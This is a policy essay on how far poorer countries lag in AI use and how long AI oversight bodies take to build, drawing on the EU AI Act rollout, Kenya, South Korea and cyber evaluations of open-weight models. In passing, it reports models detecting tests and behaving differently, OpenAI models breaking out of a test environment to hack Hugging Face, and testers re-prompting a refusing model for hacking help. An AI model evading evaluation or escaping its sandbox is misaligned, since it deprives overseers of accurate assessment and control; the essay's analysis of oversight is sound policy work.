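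Nobody can yet say how many years Nigeria is behind Singapore in Claude use per person. If Singapore's use per person doubles every year, Nigeria was about four and a half years behind in September 2025. If it doubles every six months, Nigeria was a little over two years behind. Anthropic publishes each country's share of Claude use but not the total, so outsiders can't tell which growth rate is closer to the truth.

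Fast growth in AI use among the leading countries makes even a 23-fold gap look short when measured in years, but it doesn't help use grow in the countries behind them. Growth there depends partly on the work people do. A government can help people get online within a few years, and a company can translate its chatbot even faster, but a country where most people farm will need much longer to move most of them into office work.

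## How the speed of diffusion affects where oversight is needed

A country that trails the leaders in AI use by about two years could spend those years learning from their mistakes. If clinics come to rely on a chatbot that gives bad advice, clinics in the leading countries will probably discover the problem first. But the lag does not protect local banks from criminals abroad who use AI to break into them. How much the lag helps depends on how quickly the country can set up oversight and whether the harm requires local use of AI.

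### How long a lag has to be

The case for learning from early adopters rests on four premises:

1. A harm appears when a country's AI use reaches a certain level, so the leading country experiences it first.
2. People in the leading country notice the harm, trace it to AI and agree on a remedy.
3. The same remedy works in countries that are behind.
4. A country that is behind can build a body to apply the remedy before its own use reaches the harmful level.

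The last premise is a matter of arithmetic. A late adopter is ready in time only if

usage lag > time to detect the harm and agree a remedy + build time

Build time is the number of years between a decision to regulate and having a body that can enforce the rules. Suppose, hypothetically, that the leading country takes two years to detect a harm and agree on a remedy, and the late adopter then takes four years to build its enforcement body. The late adopter would need to lag the leader by more than six years to have that body in place before the harm arrives. Real build times vary a lot.

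| Lag | Technology with this average lag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 49 years | Electricity | Ready 43 years early |
| 6 years | Internet | Ready just as the harm arrives |
| 2 years | 4G networks | Ready 4 years late |

The comparison is only indicative, because the historical figures are adoption lags, which measure first use, while the inequality requires usage lags. The gap between the earliest and latest tenths of countries also measures first use, but it is a little closer to what the inequality requires. That gap was 52 years for electricity and eight years for the internet, which would exceed the six years required under these invented times by 46 years and two years. The estimate of roughly two years for the Global South's AI use is a usage lag, and it is about four years too short.

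Even a short lag reduces the time a country spends unprotected:

years unprotected = time to detect and agree + build time − usage lag

If the leading country also takes four years to build oversight, it is unprotected for six years, and a country two years behind is unprotected for four.

A short lag also changes when a government has to decide. If oversight takes four years to build and the lag is two years, the late adopter would have to start building it two years before the leading country reaches the harmful level. Nobody would have seen the harm yet, so the late adopter could not learn from the leading country's experience.

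One way around this is to build the general parts of a regulator first. Suppose three and a half of the four years go into what any AI regulator needs, such as legal powers, trained staff and access to companies' records, and the other half-year goes into the specific remedy. A country that already has the general parts needs a lag of only two and a half years. With a two-year lag, it would be six months late instead of four years late.

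Two years may be too optimistic an estimate for detecting harm. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that AI's part in causing a harm is often indirect and far harder to predict than smoking's. Even with smoking, governments took decades to act after the dangers were widely known. A remedy copied from an earlier adopter may also be out of date, because late adopters get the newest models straight away.

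### What each harm depends on

AI can harm people in a country where hardly anyone uses it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events in which a developer builds a system, the system becomes available, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, gets into the company's files and sells them to a hostile state. The developer, the criminal and the company can all be in different countries.

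#### Harms that grow with local use

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the American company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could partly rely on diagnoses doctors had made.

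The more admissions a hospital uses an AI tool for, the more patients the tool can harm. The same is true of lenders that use AI for credit decisions. Places that use these tools intensively therefore need downstream oversight from people who can test them on local patients or borrowers.

The share of professionals who use AI is a poor guide to where oversight is needed. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, a figure that includes those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A health regulator needs to know how many diagnoses and treatments depend on AI, which neither the companies' country figures nor the business surveys measure.

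#### Harms that need only availability

AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks can reach a country as soon as criminals anywhere have access to a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption.

An attack can also be cheap. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the American research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A Firefox user could be a victim even in a country where almost no one uses AI.

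The inequality therefore depends on how long it takes criminals to get the capability, which is roughly the same for every country, and not on the local usage lag. Oversight capacity is needed where developers build the models and in every country with bank accounts, hospitals or power grids that criminals can reach online. A government should judge its need by what the best freely available models can do, what they cost to run, and how much of the country's money and infrastructure is online, rather than by its AI User Share, which is of little use here.

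Crime figures may not give much warning either. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that there is still only limited systematic data on how common they are.

Local AI use still matters a little for these harms, because attackers can hijack AI agents, and a company that runs many agents offers more targets.

#### Heavy use in one critical sector

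In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor say automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Stock exchanges responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. Few Americans had ever used a trading algorithm, so a survey of the public would not have revealed the danger.

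Suppose a country has 100 banks and only the five largest use AI. Those five use the same model to make 80% of all loans. Only 5% of banks use AI, but one flaw in the model could affect 80% of lending. The essay makes a similar point about computer worms in the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Windows.

In this case, the bank supervisor needs AI expertise even if the rest of the country hardly uses AI. It should find out what share of the banking sector's activity runs on AI and how many suppliers provide the models. The lag in the inequality should also be the sector's rather than the country's. Large banks in a poor country may buy the same systems as banks in New York in the same year, which would make their lag close to zero.

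| What the harm depends on | Examples | Where capacity must exist | What would reveal the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local use | Bad medical or credit decisions | Regulators in countries and sectors with intensive use | Share of important decisions that rely on AI |
| Availability anywhere | Fraud, cyberattacks | Developers' home countries, and every country with systems worth attacking | Abilities and cost of freely available models, and how much of the country's money and infrastructure is online |
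| Heavy use in one critical sector | Market crashes, failures at several banks at once | The sector's supervisor | Share of the sector's activity that runs on AI, and number of suppliers |

### Does slow diffusion leave time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity did. They argue that the invention of new AI methods, product development, adoption by individuals and firms, and diffusion through society each have their own speed limit. Safety is one such limit. They listed about 50 uses of prediction software for decisions about people, such as criminal risk scores, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods instead of modern AI. Organisations also slow the process, because much of what they know is unwritten and each has to work out for itself how to change.

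On this view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Governments therefore have time and many opportunities to intervene, even if models improve very quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion, which they judge by how long people use AI and for what. By that standard, AI can spread slowly even though hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within a couple of years. They point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day.

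The reply answers the objection as stated, because hospitals could take decades to reorganise even if doctors already chat to an AI at home. Later evidence is also broadly consistent with the reply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but only early and mixed evidence for whole economies. Surveys disagree on whether use of AI at work is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Hartley and colleagues found a decline, while Gallup and Bick and colleagues found continued growth.

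But personal use can spread quickly and cause harm without any organisational change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the harmful effects of flattering chatbots, including what people call "AI psychosis", took most observers by surprise. A regulator who waited for companies to reorganise would be too late to prevent those harms.

Some barriers also fall faster than the history of electricity suggests. Only a tiny share of people used reasoning models, and their habits seemed to be changing slowly. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to reason, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor report this too, and treat it as a success in product design. It means that the intensity of AI use can jump in every country at once, so no one can learn from earlier adopters.

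A long usage lag lets a country learn from earlier adopters, while slow diffusion gives it more time between the first harm and widespread harm. If all countries adopted AI in step over 30 years, none could learn from a leader, but each would still have that extra time. Suppose a harm first appears when 10% of people use a system, and the government takes six years to respond. If use grows by two percentage points a year, it will reach 22% by the time the government responds. At 7.5 points a year, it will reach 55%.

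#### The argument about misuse

Slow adoption does nothing to delay criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how resilient society is. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but not of the risks. He argues that new AI models can have dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary steps such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

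Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such restrictions punish toolmakers for what criminals do, cut off useful access, and gain only a few months. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which governments can track, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They also cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s. The government later abandoned those attempts, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

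Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on defence, and they cite the precedent of software that searches for security flaws. For years it has found flaws on a scale no human could match, and although anyone could download it, defenders used it to make their systems safer. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because that software leaves people to work out how to exploit a flaw, whereas GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

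The biggest weakness in their proposal is that it needs competent government. Resilience requires coordination among legislators, agencies, hospitals and companies, which they say the American federal government isn't well known for. This coordination would be even harder for a country with a much smaller civil service. Restrictions on developers, whatever their faults, require only a few governments to act.

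### Using the time before a capability spreads

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, offers a way to measure the time available for defence. An "adaptation buffer" is the gap between the point when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and the point when it becomes widely available:

adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

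Toner's argument depends on the difference between the best model of the day and a fixed level of ability. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, so few companies can do it and governments can watch them. But once some model can do a particular thing, such as help a novice attack a power grid, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. A permanent ban would therefore have to cover more people every year, as nuclear controls would if bombs needed less and less uranium.

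The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured part of the buffer for cyberattacks by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

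Other testers get similar results. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of a closed model from February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2's release. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. AISI adds that its result can't be used to predict when open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

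These gaps are measured from a closed model's release, so an earlier forecast would lengthen the buffer. If testers predicted a capability a year before release, the buffer would be 16 to 19 months on AISI's figures, still far short of the four-year build time in the example. A buffer is therefore useful mainly to institutions that already exist, such as a cybersecurity agency that can warn hospitals next week.

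Companies can also lengthen the adoption lag by holding a model back. According to the Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It instead gave access to selected technology companies through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before other developers built similarly capable models.

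The early results show how defenders can waste a buffer. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Mythos and other new models found more flaws, and found them faster, but that people didn't fix them any faster. Even after a fix is ready, attackers can exploit the flaw on any system where it hasn't been installed, as the Firefox test showed. Countries with few technicians will probably be slowest to install fixes, wherever the fixes come from.

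Toner acknowledges that if AI advances very fast, several threats could arrive together and the buffers could be too short. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

### When anyone can copy the model

Upstream oversight is attractive to countries with few regulators, because a dangerous model that is never released can't harm people in any country. Open-weight models limit how far a country can rely on such oversight. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, monitor their use or ban a customer, and users can often remove the safeguards. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks.

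Governments don't watch every developer equally. A voluntary White House scheme reviews some closed models for cyber risks but so far doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The number of developers also keeps growing. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

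Testing before release can miss dangers even when a developer cooperates. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

Overseeing developers can't be enough to address harms that grow with local use, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know every hospital and bank that will use it. Epic's tool looked accurate until researchers checked it on other hospitals' patients.

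Downstream regulators can't do the upstream work either. A medicines agency in Ghana has no way to test an unreleased American model for hacking skills. Upstream oversight gives everyone earlier warning, and a delay of even six months lengthens every country's buffer. Bernardi and colleagues recommend both upstream and downstream oversight. They call measures that change which AI systems exist or who can get them "capability-modifying", and measures that reduce the harm from systems already in circulation "adaptation".

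A company can adapt to AI-assisted phishing at three points. It can avoid attacks by hiding employees' contact details, defend against them with training and phishing filters, and limit the damage by planting false documents among the real ones. These measures don't depend on who built the model. Many of them aren't a regulator's job, so a country's readiness for AI-assisted crime depends on its companies and police as well as its AI laws.

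Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because free defensive tools are most useful to organisations with engineers to run them, and hospitals often have few.

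### Acting early without knowing enough

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic problem of controlling technology in 1980. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, attributes this loss of control to the interests that grow up around a technology and want it to continue.

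A usage lag can give late adopters some time when they know about a harm from the leading country's experience and can still control the technology, because few of their own people and companies depend on it. This period equals the usage lag minus the time the leader takes to detect and understand the harm. If that takes two years, a six-year lag leaves four years, and a two-year lag leaves none.

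Late adopters also have incomplete control. A country that adopts late can decide whether its own hospitals use a system, but by then the developer may be a huge company with customers worldwide and little reason to redesign the product for a small country. If a model's weights are released openly, control over the model ends on the day of release, however few people use it.

Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct later. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect this incremental approach to the modern debate about how to hold innovators accountable. For AI, the approach favours licences that expire and limited trials over permanent approvals or bans. Staged release, where a developer widens access step by step, also fits this approach, as long as the developer keeps the weights private.

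#### Does early regulation slow useful adoption?

Regulation can slow the spread of AI, and sometimes that is the aim. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the American medical device regulator with slowing AI in dangerous uses, and more checks on the sepsis tool would have been worth a delay. They worry about badly drawn rules. If a law labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", software that reads scanned forms faces the same requirements as software that rejects claims.

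Rules sped up adoption in two US cases. A 2000 law made electronic signatures valid across the country, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. In both cases, legal uncertainty had been holding people back. The examples don't show that early rules help where the law is already clear.

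A country can estimate how much AI use it would lose by slowing all adoption. In Bora, the imaginary country with ten million working-age people, 24% of them use an AI assistant in 2033. At three percentage points a year, use reaches 30% in 2035. A rule that cuts growth to two points a year delays this until 2036. By then, Borans have lost 450,000 person-years of use (an average of 1.5 percentage points over three years), and their regulators have gained one year. A rule that covered only loan decisions could give the bank supervisor the same extra year without affecting most other users.

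Some critics use the view of AI as a normal technology to argue against regulation in general. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, argues that this goes too far because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

### Should poor countries build capacity before use is high?

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies, which will help however AI develops, such as more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and rules for reporting incidents. Their usefulness in any scenario is the best argument for building capacity early, but it doesn't account for the other work the same people could do. For example, a health ministry that moves five of its ten good engineers to AI may regret it if its vaccine records stop working.

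How soon a country needs oversight depends on the harm. Criminals with AI can already reach a poor country's banks and mobile-money users, so better fraud investigation and cybersecurity are worth paying for now. They would be useful even if AI never improved, because ordinary fraud is common too. Supervisors of sectors that already use AI heavily also can't delay.

When a harm grows with local use, it can make sense to delay building oversight, as long as someone monitors that use. Suppose a country expects AI use in its hospitals to reach a harmful level in ten years and needs four years to build an inspectorate of 20 people. If it starts today, the inspectorate will be ready six years early and will use 120 staff-years before it is needed. If three people instead monitor hospitals for six years before the country starts building the inspectorate, they will use 18 staff-years.

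The danger is that the team sounds the alarm too late. It has to act when use is still well below the harmful level:

level at which to start building = harmful level ÷ (yearly growth factor ^ build time)

If the harmful level of AI use is 25% of diagnoses and use grows by half each year, the country should start building oversight when AI reaches about 5%. If use doubles every year, it should start at 1.6%, which a small survey could easily miss. The formula is only a rough guide, since a single product release can change the growth rate.

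Faster growth therefore makes it more important to shorten the time needed to build an oversight team. A health ministry can establish the legal powers, require hospitals to report which AI systems they use, and train a few existing inspectors years before it needs a full team. If those steps cut the remaining build time from four years to one, the country can wait until AI reaches 12.5% of diagnoses before building the rest of the team, even if use doubles every year.

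## Where oversight capacity exists and how long it takes to build

Denmark's law naming its AI supervisors took effect on 2 August 2025, the day the EU's AI Act required it. A year later, when EU rules on labelling chatbots and manipulated images began to apply, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no national supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain. The 2025 law may have covered only the parts of the Act that applied at the time. In either case, counting laws to measure readiness would have placed Denmark among the best-prepared countries in Europe.

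Better evidence of oversight capacity comes from a regulator's legal powers, staff, budget, technical skill, access to models, and inspections. A country can have some of these without the others. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities can demand documents, data sets and source code under the Act. But an office staffed only by lawyers couldn't do much with the source code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has money and skilled testers, but no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

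The number of inspections is probably the most informative measure of oversight capacity, because a regulator needs some of every other kind of capacity to carry one out. EU authorities must report to the Commission every year, which may eventually produce comparable counts. Those counts would still need careful interpretation, since reading a company's paperwork and testing its system could each count as one inspection.

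Laws can also create work much faster than governments can hire people to do it. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* counts 88 responsibilities that the Act gives to national governments, including 18 just for setting up the supervision system.

### What the IMF's index measures

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores 174 economies from 0 to 1, using data up to 2023. It averages four equally weighted parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Each part is itself an average of indicators, which the IMF first puts on a common scale:

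scaled indicator = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The regulation part of the index uses surveys of perceptions to score how well a country's laws adapt to digital business, how effective its government is, and how far citizens can hold it to account. Nothing in the index measures an AI regulator's staff, budget or powers, so hiring 500 inspectors would raise a country's score only if the people surveyed came to think better of its government. Landline telephones per person, by contrast, make up 2.5% of the total score, because they are one of ten indicators of digital infrastructure, which is a quarter of the index.

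IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* gives scores of 0.80 for Singapore, 0.78 for Denmark, 0.77 for the United States, 0.49 for India and 0.38 for Bangladesh. Denmark can score high despite its missing supervisor because the index measures readiness to adopt AI. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries. Still, a low score for government effectiveness is a reasonable sign that a new regulator will struggle, whatever the terms of its founding law.

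### The EU's timetable

The AI Act is the best-documented case of how long oversight takes to build. The dates below reflect the EU's July 2026 changes.

| Date | Step | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| February 2025 | First eight bans take effect | 3.8 |
| August 2025 | Deadline for naming national authorities | 4.3 |
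| August 2026 | Commission can enforce rules on general-purpose models | 5.3 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 7.3 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the first bans, which cover practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The bans took effect six months before any country had to name an authority to enforce them.

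Most EU member states missed the deadline for naming the two authorities they needed to oversee AI. One authority checks AI systems on the market, and the other appoints the bodies that assess certain systems before sale. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine of the 27 states had named both authorities, 12 had got partway and six had named neither, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Three of the nine (Italy, Slovenia and Finland) passed laws that took effect only after the deadline, so at most six states met it.

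Sources differ even on how many countries have a regulator. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March, three of which the Commission marked as awaiting final adoption. The list omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Future of Life Institute counted as finished, but included Latvia, where the institute had found only recommendations.

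Countries designed their oversight very differently. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market checks among 15 existing bodies. Poland plans a new commission, and its lower house passed the necessary bill only in June 2026. Spain started early, founding a dedicated AI agency in 2023, before the EU AI Act was law, but three years later the law naming its second authority was still a draft.

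Assigning AI oversight to an existing agency can also be slow. Germany chose its telecoms and energy regulator, the Federal Network Agency, but the law giving it the job took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national governance among the reasons for amending the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. This gives companies more time to prepare, but leaves people whose job or loan applications are assessed using AI without the rules' protection for more than a year longer. The regulation also added a ninth ban, which applies from December 2026 and covers AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

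#### Staff in Brussels

The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

Reports differ on how many people at the European Commission's AI Office enforce the EU AI Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the team at 36. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes an expansion by 38 people. Adding the 38 to the 40 would be a mistake, because two months later the *New York Times*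 still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The 36 and the 38 therefore probably refer to much the same team.

The EU AI Office has grown. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff roughly half a year before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. About 30 worked on implementing the AI Act, and Voss wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the office also planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out systems under supervision.

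More staff wouldn't have solved every problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Uuk notes that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act.

### South Korea, Kenya and the two-year lag

South Korean legislators passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after debating AI bills since 2020. The Act took effect in January 2026, and the government promised at least a year without fines. The earliest possible fine is therefore in January 2027, just over two years after the vote. Meanwhile, Microsoft estimates that the share of South Koreans who use AI grew by more than half in about a year.

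Kenya has no comparable AI regulator, but it has built a data protection office that can act when AI systems use personal data. Parliament passed the data protection law in November 2019, the first commissioner took office a year later, and by early 2023 the office had fined the Kenyan arm of the phone maker Oppo. Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, took about three years to go from passing the law to issuing a fine, which compares reasonably well with the pace in Europe.

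Kenya also shows that a regulator can have the power to give an order without the power to enforce it. In May 2023 the data protection office told Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, to stop collecting data. The scanning continued until the interior ministry suspended it in August.

All three cases took two to three years to get from a law to a body that could punish someone.

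| Case | Drafting and debate | Law to first possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
| South Korea, AI | About 4 years | At least 2.1 years |
| Kenya, data protection | Not counted | About 3 years |

The Global South's AI use is about two years behind the North's. Even if the leading countries detected a harm and agreed on a remedy instantly, a country with that lag would need to have its law ready on the same day to finish in time at the EU's or South Korea's pace. If it had to draft the law first, as the EU did, it would be 3.3 years late:

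years unprotected = 0 + (3.3 + 2.0) − 2 = 3.3

A country can build oversight capacity faster by copying a foreign law or giving new duties to an existing agency. But Germany had an agency and a European law to work from, and it still took two years after the law entered into force to put its regulator in place.

### Who tests the models

Technical teams can grow much faster than legal powers. Less than three months after its founding in 2023, the UK's AISI had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. After more than 100 days, the EU AI Office still had no head of AI safety. AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. Transformer found that at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

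Voss's claim that Britain had five times the EU's capacity, with more than 150 staff against 30, compares the whole of one organisation with part of another and ignores the EU's power to fine companies. But if the EU struggles to keep its specialists, the governments of Bangladesh or Uganda would find it even harder.

Testing capacity is concentrated in rich countries. When governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was the only African member. The best-known private evaluators, such as METR in California and Apollo Research in London, are also in rich countries.

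#### Can other countries see the results?

Anyone can read what these bodies publish. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both released their findings on GLM-5.2's hacking abilities. Bengio and colleagues published their international review of AI risks under an open licence, with advice from experts nominated by Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines, among others. But the review comes out only occasionally, and the 2026 edition appeared in February, two months before the large jump in closed models' hacking abilities.

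Results from unreleased models are harder to get because developers usually decide who has access. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too good at hacking for general release. A small country without such an offer has to wait for others to publish their results, and no treaty obliges an institute to warn it.

Finland and Norway lead an initiative to create an international body that would monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it, and the EU supports it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Neither body would help much if developers could choose what to disclose. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check them. In November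 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where the EU was affected.

### Capacity beside use

The table lists oversight alongside Microsoft's estimates of AI use for the second quarter of 2026. It doesn't include Microsoft's estimate for Bangladesh, so the Bangladesh entry relies on Bengio and colleagues' judgement about much of Asia.

| Country | Share who use AI | Oversight in place | Main weakness |
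|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | Minister for AI since 2017; no general AI law by the end of 2025 | The government promotes AI, invests in it and supervises it |
| Ireland | 49.9% | 15 existing bodies with powers under the AI Act | Coordinating office not due until August 2026 |
| South Korea | 40.6% | AI law in force; safety institute | No fines before 2027 |
| Germany | 32.3% | Federal Network Agency, since July 2026 | Main high-risk rules not in force until December 2027 |
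| Bangladesh | Probably below 10% | Mainly general banking and criminal law | Exposed to attacks from abroad |

The United Arab Emirates may be able to act on a harm faster than any democracy, because few institutions can block its government. But this concentration of power also makes it less likely that anyone will expose a harm the government would rather ignore. Political parties are illegal, the authorities tightly control the press, and a state-backed fund, MGX, has invested in OpenAI. The UAE may therefore be a poor source of early warnings for other countries, even though it has the highest measured AI use.

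In 2016, hackers stole $81 million from the Bangladeshi central bank's account in New York. They didn't need AI, and nobody in Bangladesh had to adopt their tools. AI makes such crimes easier, so Bangladesh most urgently needs security staff at its banks.

### How medicine and aviation help small regulators

Most countries can't test every new medicine or aircraft themselves, and international systems have grown up to help them.

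The World Health Organization (WHO) grades medicines regulators from maturity level 1 to 4, using more than 250 indicators. A level 3 regulator is stable and works well. About 70% of countries fall short of level 3, but nine African countries had reached it by August 2025. Rwanda, a low-income country, created its medicines authority in 2018 and reached level 3 in December 2024, nearly seven years later.

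While a regulator builds capacity, it can use other regulators' assessments instead of repeating every one, a practice called reliance. Under a WHO procedure, it can receive the full assessment of a medicine in confidence from WHO or a stronger regulator, and aims to decide within 90 days. It still makes its own decision and can take local conditions into account.

In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors examine eight elements of safety oversight, including laws, qualified staff, licensing and surveillance. A country's score is the share of applicable audit questions with a satisfactory answer:

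score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions

The world average has been around 70% in recent years. Because the audit assesses laws and inspections separately, a country can't get full marks just by having a well-written law that nobody enforces. A similar audit for AI would have shown that Danes had nowhere to complain.

Countries take aviation audits seriously partly because their airlines can lose access to American or European airports if oversight is weak. AI has no equivalent penalty, since a country with weak AI oversight doesn't lose access to foreign models. ICAO's method of measuring capacity would be much easier to apply to AI than its incentives.

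#### Which findings travel

Reliance works for medicines because a tablet approved in Switzerland is chemically the same in Rwanda and has a stated purpose and dose. Some findings about AI also hold in every country. If AISI shows that a model can break into a corporate network, the model can do so from any country, and a regulator in Ghana would gain nothing by repeating the test.

Findings about a model's usefulness or reliability in one country often don't hold in another. OpenAI's models used to do much worse in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese regulator could have learned little from an English assessment about how often the models would mislead people in Japan. The gap has since almost closed for Japanese, but it may not have closed for languages with little digital text. If a foreign regulator had approved Epic's sepsis tool based on the company's own tests, the tool's mistakes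 would have spread to more hospitals.

Updates also make it harder to rely on a foreign assessment. A drug company can't change a tablet's formula overnight, but when OpenAI released GPT-5, the share of ordinary users' requests that went to reasoning models changed almost immediately. An assessment would need to name the exact version it covered, and the developer would have to tell every regulator relying on it when that version changed.

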